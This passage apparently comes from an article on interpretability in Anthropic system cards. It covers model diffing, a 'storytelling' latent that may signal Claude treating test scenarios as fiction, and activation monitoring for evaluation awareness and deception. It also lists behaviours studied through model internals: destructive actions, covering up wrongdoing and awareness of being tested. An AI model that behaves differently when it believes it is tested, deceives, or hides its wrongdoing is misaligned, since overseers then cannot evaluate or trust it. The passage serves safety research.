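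This was an attempt to discover changes in a real model. Researchers had not planted any of them, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. Anthropic says the significance of the storytelling latent is unclear and suggests that Claude may increasingly regard the scenarios as fiction. That would be a form of evaluation awareness. However, when the researchers monitored a list of latents chosen in advance, on a subset of training transcripts, they saw no substantial increase in those for evaluation awareness or deception. The list may not have included the relevant concept.

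Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a section on white-box model diffing, which compares models using their internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists no section under that name. Apart from large-scale monitoring of activations during training, its work on internals is organised around particular behaviours, such as destructive actions, covering up wrongdoing and awareness of being tested.
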